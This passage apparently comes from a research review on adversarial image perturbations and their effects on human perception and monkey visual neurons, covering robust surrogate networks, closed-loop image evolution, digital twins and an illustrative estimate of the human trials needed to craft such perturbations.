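An ordinary surrogate is a poor match for a robust model, and seems to be a poor match for people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from three versions adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They made the images with PGD and recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterwards, and people then chose one of nine animal categories.

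The main results are for perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30 on 224×224 images. A perturbation with norm 30 changes pixel values by a root mean square of about 20 brightness levels, which is more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed. A norm of 30 is also about 2.4 times the l2 budget in the main P-RGF experiments.

At a budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of human reports away from the original category. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. This is consistent with the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with ordinary networks, because asking people to categorize a single picture is a much less sensitive test than asking them to compare two versions of it.

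Perturbations from the robust networks could also steer people towards a chosen category. In targeted attacks at a budget of 30, people reported the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. By Gaziv and colleagues' measure, the share of reports naming the target rose above 10% at a budget of about 9 for the network trained at 3, and about 11 for the one trained at 10. For the ordinary network, the share never reached 10% in the range they tested.

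Gaziv and colleagues tried only a few levels of adversarial training, and an intermediate level worked best. The network trained at 1 was less effective than the one trained at 3, and the network trained at 10 needed larger perturbations to cause the same disruption. Networks trained with an l-infinity budget steered people much less effectively than those trained with an l2 budget.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested the images on a second network with the same architecture and training but different starting weights. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. A robust surrogate is therefore a much better guide to human vision than an ordinary one, but it is a better guide still to a similar network.

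### Whether the perturbation draws the other class

A perturbation that makes 90% of people stop reporting a dog may have removed the dog from the picture. If it has replaced the dog with a recognisable bird, people who answer "bird" are right, because the image's correct class has changed. Gaziv and colleagues presented their finding as evidence that human perception is unstable near ordinary photographs, but that conclusion depends on whether a distance of 30 counts as near.

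They chose the limit partly because people still recognise photographs after random changes of that length. But this is weak evidence about how much an optimised perturbation of the same length could change what people see. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 30 typically moves the image only about 0.08 along any particular direction, while an optimised one can use its whole length to draw an ear or a wing.

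Two of their other results also suggest that the network draws the target animal into the image. The disruption hardly varied for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas mistakes made in haste should become less common with more time. When the starting image was plain noise, people reported the target 70% of the time, more often than when it was a photograph. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so the network must have drawn one in those cases.

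The main reply is that crude drawing does not work at this perturbation size. Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a picture of the target category and reduced the change to the same length. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance, and people's reports stayed at their starting level. The robust network's perturbations evidently suggest the target much more efficiently, but that does not show that the picture still belongs to its original class.

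Results at small budgets answer the objection better. A change of 2 brightness levels can hardly make an image depict a cat, yet it still moved people's choices in the predicted direction, and people chose differently between the same two images when asked different questions. But the bias at that budget was small. The large effects come from budgets at which the class may really have changed, so the two sets of results together don't show that tiny perturbations cause frequent misreports.

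The 2018 experiment comes closest to showing people misreport a picture whose true class has not changed. People who saw one spider picture briefly often took it for a snake, and Elsayed and colleagues compared their answers with those of 13 participants in an untimed email survey. The researchers also noted that human labels can establish what a picture really shows when the target is a machine, but not when the aim is to fool a person who has unlimited time. That case requires some other standard of truth. For brief displays, a separate group could label every perturbed picture without a time limit.

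People may also agree with a network's label without being fooled by the image. For example, someone can recognize that a machine would label a texture a baseball without seeing a baseball themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including television static and collages of features.

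Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and vision models on adversarial images was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and depended on which answers the experiment offered. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. They attributed much of what remained to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

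This objection also applies, though less directly, to small perturbations of photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues told participants that a machine was doing the same task and that the researchers would compare the answers. A participant who noticed faint fur-like lines and reasoned that this must be the "cat" version would add to the measured bias. However, the researchers found no evidence that more noticeable perturbations had a larger effect, and they had asked participants to rely on their own perception.

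### Responses in the visual cortex

Brain recordings can show whether a perturbation has an effect that doesn't appear in people's answers. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. The participants looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared clean, with random noise, and with perturbations from two gradient-based attacks that made the VGG-19 network classify it as a gibbon. Each display lasted 300 milliseconds.

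The participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Their accuracy was 97.5% on clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% on the two kinds of adversarial picture, and 99.2% on pictures with random noise. Neither the differences in accuracy nor those in response time were statistically significant.

To compare brains with the network, Han and colleagues measured how much the response patterns differed between every pair of pictures, which gave a 48×48 table for each brain region and each network layer. They then correlated the brain's tables with the network's. In several visual areas, the brain's tables for adversarial pictures correlated positively with the network's average table for clean pictures, but its tables for clean and randomly noisy pictures did not. The researchers concluded that the early visual cortex may represent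 adversarial noise differently from random noise, and that a later stage may correct for the adversarial noise before it affects perception.

The evidence for such a correction is thin. The correlations were small, and fMRI noise made even the human tables correlate weakly with one another. The behavioural task was also too coarse to reveal most changes in perception. For the 24 face pictures, even someone who saw a gibbon would have answered "animate", because a gibbon is an animal. For the 24 objects, the accuracy figures rule out frequent confusion with an animal, but 14 people with nearly perfect scores are too few to reveal a bias of a few percentage points. The perturbations also came from a single ordinary network, not from the kinds of surrogate that later proved most effective on people. The study therefore suggests that a perturbation can alter the brain's response without causing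 a misreport, but it leaves open whether the altered response biases finer judgements.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tests the link between robust networks and human vision using images that vary as much as possible while a network's response stays the same. People classified these images more accurately when they came from an l2-robust ResNet-50 than when they came from an ordinary one. This agrees with what Gaziv and colleagues found, although it tests which changes people ignore rather than which changes alter their answers.

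*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found limits to this match. The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures on which two of them disagreed. For example, one network might assign a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each.

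On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The other viewers' majority choice predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not unrecognisable. The networks had to average about 50% because the two in a pair always gave opposite answers, but one network could still have matched people far better than the rest. In simulations where one network's predictions determined the human choices, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, far above any network's score with real people.

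The comparison is fairer for networks that were not used to make the pictures. Seventeen such networks, all robust, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that were harder to attack did not match people any better.

For someone choosing a surrogate, the difference between 50% and 67% matters more than either figure alone. A network's outputs become a much worse guide to human perception once an optimiser has searched for images that exploit that network. Using several robust networks together, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ordinary ones, might reduce this problem, but Reznik and colleagues did not test that approach.

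Their result shows that a robust surrogate's confidence in a target class is not enough to predict what people will see. It does not overturn the earlier result, because the pictures came from a generator and did not have to stay close to any photograph, and all four networks had l-infinity training, which Gaziv and colleagues had found less effective for steering people.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, improved the surrogate by training it on human answers. They generated handwritten digits near a network's boundary between two classes, such as a shape between 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. Training on these judgements raised the correlation between one network's uncertainty about a digit and people's disagreement about it from 0.08 to 0.74. Further training on each person's answers separately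 improved predictions of that person's choices for 241 of the 246 people.

In a second experiment, 18 people each judged about 500 digits, and Wei and colleagues fitted a separate network to each person. They then paired the participants and made new digits meant to look like one number to one person and a different number to the other. The share of digits on which the pair split between the two intended numbers rose by only about 3% from the first round. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%.

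These digits were ambiguous from the start, so the experiment changed how people interpreted them but did not make people misreport a clear picture. It was also not a pure transfer attack, because the viewers' earlier answers helped shape the surrogate.

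## Fitted models and closed-loop search in monkey visual cortex

Electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex can record how neurons respond to an image. Here the target is a single neuron, or the few neurons near one electrode (a recording site). Each query shows the monkey an image once, and the score is the firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) per second shortly after the image appears. Visual signals travel from the primary visual cortex (V1) through an area called V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex shapes and objects.

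Firing rates are graded, so the task resembles a score-based attack. Researchers either fit a network to recorded responses and follow that network's gradient, or use responses as they come in to guide the search directly. In most of these experiments, they look for the image that makes a neuron fire fastest and don't limit how much the image may change.

### A network fitted to V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, took the first approach. They recorded V4 sites while monkeys looked at ordinary images, then fitted a mapping from the internal activity of an image classifier to each site's firing rate. The classifier and the mapping together form a surrogate with a usable gradient. The researchers changed an image's pixels to raise the predicted firing of a chosen site, then showed the finished images to the monkeys. The procedure is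 like a transfer attack, except that the researchers had first fitted the surrogate to the target.

The synthetic images pushed V4 sites beyond the firing rates that natural images produced. In a harder test, the researchers tried to control each site in a population independently, for example by making one site fire strongly while the others stayed quiet. They report more control than anyone had achieved before, but describe the method as "not yet perfect".

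Fitting the surrogate takes many queries. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a public set of V4 recordings from three monkeys, collected with a design that matches this experiment. The monkeys saw each of 640 greyscale pictures of objects on random backgrounds 31 to 51 times, for a total of about 20,000 to 33,000 showings. But one set of recordings covers every site on the electrode array, and designing more images with the fitted model requires no further showings.

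### Evolving images from firing rates

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched the latent space of an image generator without using a model of the neuron. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a 256×256 colour image. Each experiment began with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a short blank, and a genetic algorithm ranked the codes by how many spikes their images produced. The next generation kept the ten best codes and added 30 new ones, made by mixing and randomly altering codes from the previous generation. A run lasted one to three hours and covered up to 250 generations, or 10,000 synthetic images.

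The researchers ran 46 such experiments at IT sites in six monkeys. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the experiments, and the average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly, so the monkeys had not simply become more responsive.

Evidence that the evolved images beat natural ones is less consistent. The strongest responses to evolved and reference images differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those.

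In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method of the same name on units inside artificial networks, where they could compare the result with more than 1.4 million photographs. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.7, and the best of the whole collection gave 40.6. An evolved image reached 72.4 after 10,000 queries. The gap between the two photographs shows that beating a few hundred natural images, as in the V4 experiment, is a fairly easy test.

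Like TREMBA, the search adjusts a generator's code by trial and error. However, TREMBA's generator learned to fool a surrogate, while this one, like AutoZOOM's decoder, learned only to produce realistic images. That is a weakness when an attack must stay within a perturbation budget, but in a search for high firing the final image need not resemble the first. A successful search also doesn't mean that the animal misperceives anything. Searches on one neuron repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a small pink region with dark spots. Among natural pictures, that neuron responded best to the heads and torsos of monkeys, so the search had found a pattern the neuron responds to without making it respond to the wrong thing.

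### Searching with noisy answers

A neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same image. Xiao and Kreiman modelled this variation as a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean. If a good image produces 20 spikes on average, the standard deviation is about 4.5. Measuring the difference between two similar images to within a standard error of one spike would then take 80 queries, because with 40 showings of each image the variance of the difference is 20/40 + 20/40 = 1. P-RGF relies on far smaller differences, which would be indistinguishable from the noise.

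Xiao and Kreiman compared a genetic algorithm, NES and a simple finite-difference method on simulated units from five network layers. Without noise, NES and the finite-difference method beat the genetic algorithm in three layers and lost in the other two. With noise, the finite-difference method did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers and often failed to find a good image. NES roughly matched the genetic algorithm in two layers and did worse in three. Even when a good image produced only five spikes, the genetic algorithm found images that drove about half the units more strongly than any photograph in the collection, except in the deepest layer tested.

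Later experiments replaced the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that CG-Attack also uses. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran it in monkeys with two generators at once. One generator, the kind Ponce and colleagues had used, makes texture-like images from 4,096 numbers. The other makes realistic pictures of objects from 256. A search counted as successful if firing ended significantly higher than it began. The last column gives the average number of generations that successful texture searches took to reach 80% of their gain.

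| Area | Texture generator: successes | Object generator: successes | Generations, texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 14 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 22 |

At 25 to 40 images per generation, the first 80% of the gain took roughly 250 to 400 queries in V1 and 550 to 900 in posterior IT. That is far fewer than the 10,000 images used in the longest earlier runs, but the counts exclude failed searches and the queries needed for the rest of the gain.

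The generator acts as a prior, and a smaller search space was not always easier to search. In all three areas, the object generator's first images produced stronger responses than the texture generator's. In V1 and V4, the texture generator's images soon produced stronger responses than the object generator's, and they also did so at the end of the search. In posterior IT, the final responses were about equally strong for both generators.

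Wang and Ponce also ran the searches on units in artificial networks, where the texture generator did better at every layer, including the last. It had no such advantage in posterior IT. Researchers often tune their search methods on artificial networks before using scarce recording time, and this result suggests that a network can be a poor guide to which generator will work best in the brain.

### Changing faces within a budget

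*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) limited how far the image could change and measured the effect on both monkey neurons and human viewers. The surrogate was a ResNet-101 classifier with a mapping to 22 neurons in a face-selective part of one monkey's IT. The mapping was fitted to responses to about 1,000 pictures of objects. For new pictures, the paper reports about 40% of the variance explained in one place and a correlation of 0.4 in another, which would normally mean only 16%.

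To make a human face pass for a monkey's, the researchers followed the surrogate's gradient until the predicted responses of the 22 neurons resembled the average pattern for monkey faces. They set the budget as a mean squared change of 200 to 800, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For their 224×224 greyscale images, this equals an l2 length of 12.4 to 24.8 when brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At the upper limit, the root-mean-square change is 28 brightness levels, compared with about 20 in the main experiments of Gaziv and colleagues.

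They compared the fitted surrogate with several other methods. One blended the picture with the nearest example of the target category, sometimes after shifting, rotating or resizing that example to fit. Another blended the picture with the output of CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one category to another. A third made ordinary adversarial examples against 14 classifiers at once.

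Two monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the image's category from the neurons' responses. An altered image succeeded if this classifier assigned it to the target category. Online participants saw each image for at least a second and chose between the two categories. The table gives the best method at the largest budget and the l2 length at which the best method would change half of people's answers.

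| Change | Best on monkey neurons | Best on people | Length for half of people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | CycleGAN blend, 21% | Fitted surrogate, 64% | 24.1 |
| Monkey face to human face | Aligned blend, 69% | Aligned blend, 77% | 20.6 |
| Noise to human face | Aligned blend, 91% | Plain blend, 94% | 7.3 (extrapolated) |

The fitted surrogate worked best on people only in the hardest direction, from human to monkey. There it clearly beat blending, while the perturbations made against 14 ordinary classifiers had little effect on people or neurons. This is the best evidence in the study that fitting a network to neurons makes it a better guide to human perception. But the attacks also had different goals, since the one using the fitted surrogate matched a pattern of internal responses and the ordinary one raised a class score. Matching internal features in the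 same network without fitting it to neural data would have shown how much the recordings contributed.

The neural results are harder to interpret. In the human-to-monkey direction, the fitted surrogate succeeded on 19% of images, but upside-down CycleGAN perturbations succeeded on 16%, even though people did not see those images as monkeys. In the monkey-to-human direction, blurring and other untargeted damage also worked well on the neurons, so Yuan and colleagues drew no conclusion from the 69% success rate. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, so the experiment did not measure what they perceived.

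As with Gaziv and colleagues' images, many of these pictures may really have changed class, most obviously the blends, which contain part of a real face. The human-to-monkey images were still much closer to the original than to any real monkey face in the collection, but they could still have changed class.

The classifiers were far easier to fool than the people. The 14 classifiers labeled half of the human faces as monkeys at a perturbation length of about 1.3, roughly one-nineteenth of the length needed to fool people. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had the classifiers' exact gradients but only a rough surrogate for the human visual system.

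That surrogate also generalised poorly, which more gradient steps could not correct. Models fitted to responses to unaltered faces predicted responses to altered faces poorly. They did no better when the researchers fitted them to one category of ordinary pictures and tested them on another, and the problem persisted across eight networks and four fitting methods. An optimiser moves away from the images used to fit the model, so the model's predictions become least reliable on the images that matter most to the attack.

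### Refitting the model every day

Xiao and Kreiman had suggested combining the two approaches, because a fitted model can be queried without limit and live responses show where the model is wrong. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) did this with 21 IT sites in one monkey. Its perturbation budgets were also much smaller, mostly l2 lengths from 1 to 10 on colour images. Changing one pixel from black to white already gives a length of 1.73.

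The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added layer that predicted each site's response. On the first day, this layer had random weights. For each site and image, the researchers ran PGD twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the perturbation with the larger predicted effect. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images in random order, retrained the whole network on the responses, and used the new version to perturb a new batch of images the next day. The experiment ran for six days, with sessions of about five hours.

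Perturbations of length 1 changed the responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. Over the same period, the fitting data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, so some of the improvement may come from having more data, regardless of which images the monkey saw. A comparison model fitted to the same number of ordinary images would have shown how much the feedback added.

Choosing the right starting network also helped. Guo and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training on three tests of similarity to IT. The network trained with an l2 budget of 2 scored best on all three. Gaziv and colleagues later found that a moderate budget of 3 also worked best for changing people's answers.

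To measure a site's sensitivity, the researchers averaged the largest change they could produce within the budget and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images:

sensitivity = average of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r is the response, x the image and δ the perturbation. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the response by as much as responses typically vary from one photograph to another. The researchers counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, because random variation would make the absolute difference positive even if the perturbation did nothing.

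All 21 sites were sensitive to these perturbations, which had much larger effects than random noise or blending with another picture. Guo and colleagues also perturbed pictures from the category that a site responded to least, to raise its firing. At an average perturbation length of about 4, the response matched the site's response to its preferred category. At a length of 10, the average rate was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like members of the preferred category.

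People could hardly see the smallest changes. In an online test, 50 participants judged whether two images were identical. They were right 51% of the time for perturbations of length 1, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different pictures, so inattention does not explain the result.

### Are IT neurons less robust than networks?

Guo and colleagues then applied the same measure to units in artificial networks. IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The researchers conclude that individual units in adversarially trained networks are already at least as robust as IT sites.

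The difference in access strengthens their conclusion. They attacked the network units with exact gradients and took the best of 100 attempts, but they attacked the neurons using an imperfect surrogate. A better surrogate could only have raised the sensitivity they found in IT.

However, recognition depends on many neurons together, and the researchers designed each perturbation for one site. A change that strongly drives one site may barely affect the rest of the population, so brain areas that take input from that population could be unaffected by it. Small, coordinated changes in many units can also alter a decision without changing any single unit very much. Two systems with equally sensitive single units can therefore differ considerably in how robust their final decisions are. The sample was also small, with 21 sites in one animal.

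Guo and colleagues estimated average changes in firing, but a viewer who sees a picture once gets only one noisy response. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding random variation to a network's responses made it less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In those networks, responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlapped. A shift in a neuron's average response could similarly be too small to matter on a single viewing, although the noise also makes clean images harder to recognise.

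Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems so robust when single neurons are not. Perception may be less robust than people assume, or the population of neurons in IT or a later area may correct the errors. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues give the first explanation some support, but with larger perturbations. A perturbation of length about 4 was enough to override a single site's preference, whereas people began to report the intended animal noticeably often only at a length of about 9. Error correction could explain that gap, but so could Gaziv and colleagues' use of networks that had not been fitted to the viewers' brains.

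### Digital twins of visual neurons

A digital twin is a network trained to predict how particular recorded neurons will respond to any image. Researchers use digital twins mainly to study what neurons respond to, but they use the same methods as an attacker with a fitted surrogate. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* built twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 and followed the gradient up and down to find the images that should excite each neuron most and least. It also ran more than a million naturalistic images through the twins. Showing that many images to a live animal would take days of continuous recording, even at four images per second.

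Experiments on mice show that a twin's directions can be much better than random ones. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a test in V1 that began with the image the twin predicted would excite each neuron most. The researchers used the twin to find varied images that should excite the neuron nearly as well, and made control images by changing the best image in random directions. The controls stayed closer to the best image than any of the twin's variants did, yet drew only 55% as strong a response from the real neurons. The difference was clear on average, but it was significant for only 37% of individual neurons, or 21% after correction for the number of tests.

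The same approach extends to models of the human brain fitted to fMRI scans. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* fitted models to responses in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search an image generator for pictures that would activate the models. The algorithm resembles the one used in monkeys, but its scores came from the fitted models instead of a live brain. Such a search can run for any number of generations without tiring a volunteer. However, it can also drift towards images that activate only the model, and nothing would correct this without new scans during the search.

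## What a brain-fitted surrogate would save against a human viewer

Researchers can query a network fitted to brain scans as often as they like, but an attacker who wants to change what people see eventually has to test the images on people. The number of human trials the surrogate saves depends on how many trials it takes to measure the effect of a small change to an image, and on how well the surrogate's gradient matches the viewer's.

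Let p(x) be the probability that a viewer gives a particular answer, such as "cat", when shown the image x. For a small change δ,

p(x + δ) − p(x) ≈ ∇p · δ

The attacker wants to know ∇p, the direction in which the probability rises fastest. The alignment α is now the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and ∇p.

### What one human answer is worth

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores gets a number close to p, the probability of a given answer, from each query, but a person gives only one answer at a time, so the attacker has to estimate p by counting many answers. Near p = 0.5, a single answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, ten times as large as a 5-point shift in p.

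Because a hesitant viewer's answers vary, their average can reveal the effect of a small change to an image that would leave a classifier's label the same. A confident viewer's answers hardly vary, so experimenters use brief displays, ambiguous pictures or comparisons between two versions of one photograph to keep the average away from 0% and 100%.

Human answers are also slow and fairly expensive. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, participants completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes, or one every six seconds, and were paid $12 an hour. That is about $20 per thousand answers, eight times the price quoted earlier for a commercial content filter.

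People get tired, remember pictures they have seen and adapt to repeated patterns, so the same person may answer differently by the thousandth query. Memory is a good reason to show each participant only one version of each picture, as *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) did. An attack that adjusts a single image step by step can't do this with one viewer. Viewers can also be inattentive. Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people to judge ambiguous digits and excluded 154 because of their answers on check trials.

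Asking viewers how confident they are in each choice could reduce the number of trials an attacker needs. Reznik and colleagues gave participants six buttons, one for each combination of two classes and three confidence levels. When participants said they were certain, their choice matched the majority choice of the other viewers about 93% of the time, compared with about 86% over all trials. The calculation below assumes two-way answers without confidence ratings.

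### An illustrative trial budget

Suppose a viewer gives the target answer 50% of the time for the original image and 55% of the time after a step along the surrogate's gradient. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, this gives about 1,560 trials per condition. At six seconds per trial, the two conditions take about five hours and cost about $60 at the rate Reznik and colleagues paid. A 5-point shift is realistic, since Veerabadran and colleagues found biases of about that size in two-way comparisons.

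In a space of D = 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√D, or 0.0026, with the viewer's gradient. If the surrogate's α is 0.1, a random step of the same length has about 1/39 of the effect, a shift of 0.13 percentage points. The number of trials needed grows with the square of that ratio, so detecting the shift takes about 1,500 times as many, or 2.4 million per condition. Together, the two conditions would take about 7,800 hours and cost $93,000. A single viewer working two hours a day would need more than ten years.

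The calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that p changes in proportion to step length, the viewer's tendencies stay constant and the answers are independent. The next table varies the quality of the surrogate for the same viewer and step length.

| Alignment α | Shift along the surrogate's gradient | Trials per condition | Trials for a random direction, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 15 |
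| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,270 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,560 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 385 | 6,100 |

The multiples are close to the number of random queries that one transfer gradient replaces in P-RGF, because both grow as α²D. An α of 0.01 was still useful against a classifier because each query took little time and returned an exact answer, but confirming a single step at that alignment with a human viewer takes 314,000 trials across the two conditions.

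Random search needs fewer trials in a smaller space, which reduces the surrogate's advantage. If the attacker draws random patterns from the 7,500-dimensional low-resolution space used in P-RGF, and this space contains the viewer's whole gradient, a random direction takes about 118,000 trials per condition. Under the same assumption, it takes about 25,000 in a 1,568-dimensional space, the size of TREMBA's latent code. That is 16 times as many as the surrogate's direction takes. If the space contains only a quarter of the gradient's squared length, these counts are four times as high. Human vision is insensitive to very fine detail, so much of ∇p probably lies in coarse patterns. Comparing a surrogate with random pixel noise therefore exaggerates its advantage over a random search limited to coarse patterns.

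These figures are for testing one direction, and most random directions are not worth finding. To build a direction as good as the surrogate's, the attacker could show a new random pattern on every trial, add it to a running total when the viewer gives the target answer and subtract it otherwise. Vision scientists call this approach reverse correlation. For the viewer in this example, the expected squared cosine after N trials is about

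N / (N + D²)

Reaching a cosine of 0.1 in the full image space takes about 230 million trials. In a 1,568-dimensional space that contains the whole gradient, it takes about 25,000 trials, or roughly 40 hours, which is long but feasible. This suggests that a well-chosen generator could partly replace a surrogate in experiments with people, as it did with neurons.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. If a step with α = 0.1 shifts the answers by 5 points, a step of the same length along the true gradient should shift them by 50, from 50% to 100%. A real probability levels off before reaching 100%. The attacker could use shorter steps, but halving the step length would halve every shift and quadruple every trial count. The multiples would stay the same.

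Stable responses matter even more. If the viewer's preference for one answer drifts by a single percentage point during the experiment, a 5-point effect is still visible, but an effect of 0.13 points can disappear. Mixing the two conditions in random order removes much of the drift, but it does not correct for the viewer learning to recognise the images.

### Measuring the alignment with a person

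P-RGF estimates α by measuring the target's slope along ten random directions. By the standard used above, doing the same with a person would take about 47 million trials. This makes a direct estimate impractical, but two easier measurements are possible.

Comparing two surrogates gives the ratio of their alignments (α) with the true gradient, ∇p. When the surrogates produce steps of the same length on the same image, the shifts in a viewer's answers are proportional to their alignments, and the unknown length of ∇p cancels. A comparison can also put an upper limit on a surrogate's alignment, because no direction shifts answers more than the true gradient for a sufficiently small step. If one perturbation shifts answers by 50 points and a surrogate's equally long perturbation shifts them by 5, the surrogate's α is at most 0.1. Gaziv and colleagues' comparison of robust and ordinary networks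 suggests that the ordinary network's alignment was low, although their perturbations were too large for the linear approximation to be reliable.

The closest direct test of a model's gradients on people concerns whether they can see a change, rather than what they call the object. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, asked models which small changes to a photograph would be most and least visible, then measured how visible those changes were to people. If f(x) is the list of a model's responses to an image and every response has the same amount of random noise, the model's sensitivity to small changes depends on the Fisher information matrix

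J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x)

The eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue is the change the model predicts people will notice most easily, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the change it predicts they will notice least. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the predicted detection threshold is proportional to 1/√λ. For a model with a single output, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the gradient, so the method extends the transfer gradient to models with many outputs.

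On each trial, a person saw the original photograph and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The researchers adjusted the strength of the distortion over 120 trials to estimate the threshold at which the person was right 75% of the time. If a model ranks changes as people do, its "least visible" distortion should have a high threshold and its "most visible" distortion a low one. The researchers scored each model by the average logarithm of the ratio between these two thresholds, using six photographs.

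The method needs few trials because the experimenter can strengthen a distortion until it becomes visible, which an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can't do. A random change would have to be about 39 times as long to match a prior with α = 0.1. Matching a surrogate perturbation with an l2 length of 1 would therefore take random noise with a root-mean-square change of about 26 brightness levels.

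Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict a large set of human ratings of distorted images. One was a general convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another, called On-Off, had only 12 parameters and was based on the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. It included gain control, which scales each response according to the local brightness and contrast. The convolutional network predicted ratings held back from training slightly better than On-Off did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.82. But On-Off was much better at predicting how sensitive 19 people were to distortions generated from the models.

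A simpler version of On-Off had a correlation of only 0.74 with the held-out ratings, yet its distortions also matched human sensitivity significantly better than the convolutional network's. Someone choosing between these two surrogates by their accuracy on the ratings would have picked the one that matched human sensitivity less well.

The test is a limited measure of α. Detection thresholds don't show which answer a change favours, and a distortion can be very visible without making a dog look more like a cat. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) also notes that the method examines only the two extreme directions, so it cannot distinguish models that differ only in the directions between them.

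### Why accurate predictions can have wrong gradients

A model can predict responses to photographs perfectly and still have a poor gradient, because photographs are only a small part of all possible images. Suppose the model also responds to a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. Its predictions for photographs are unaffected, so no test on photographs can reveal the error, but its gradient gains a component at right angles to the correct one. If that component is ten times as long as the correct gradient, α is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

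Brain data sets are too small to rule out many such components. A thousand photographs can differ from their average in at most 999 independent directions, so they cannot constrain a linear model in the other 149,529. The rest of a fitted model's gradient comes from the underlying network and the assumptions used to fit the model.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used fMRI recordings of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. For each of 14 pretrained networks, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's features to responses in brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes, leaving the network itself unchanged. The fitted models predicted held-out responses about equally well. Small perturbations with an l2 norm of 5 greatly changed many of the predictions, but perturbations made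 for one model had little effect on the others. Pilot tests suggested that people could not see changes of this size.

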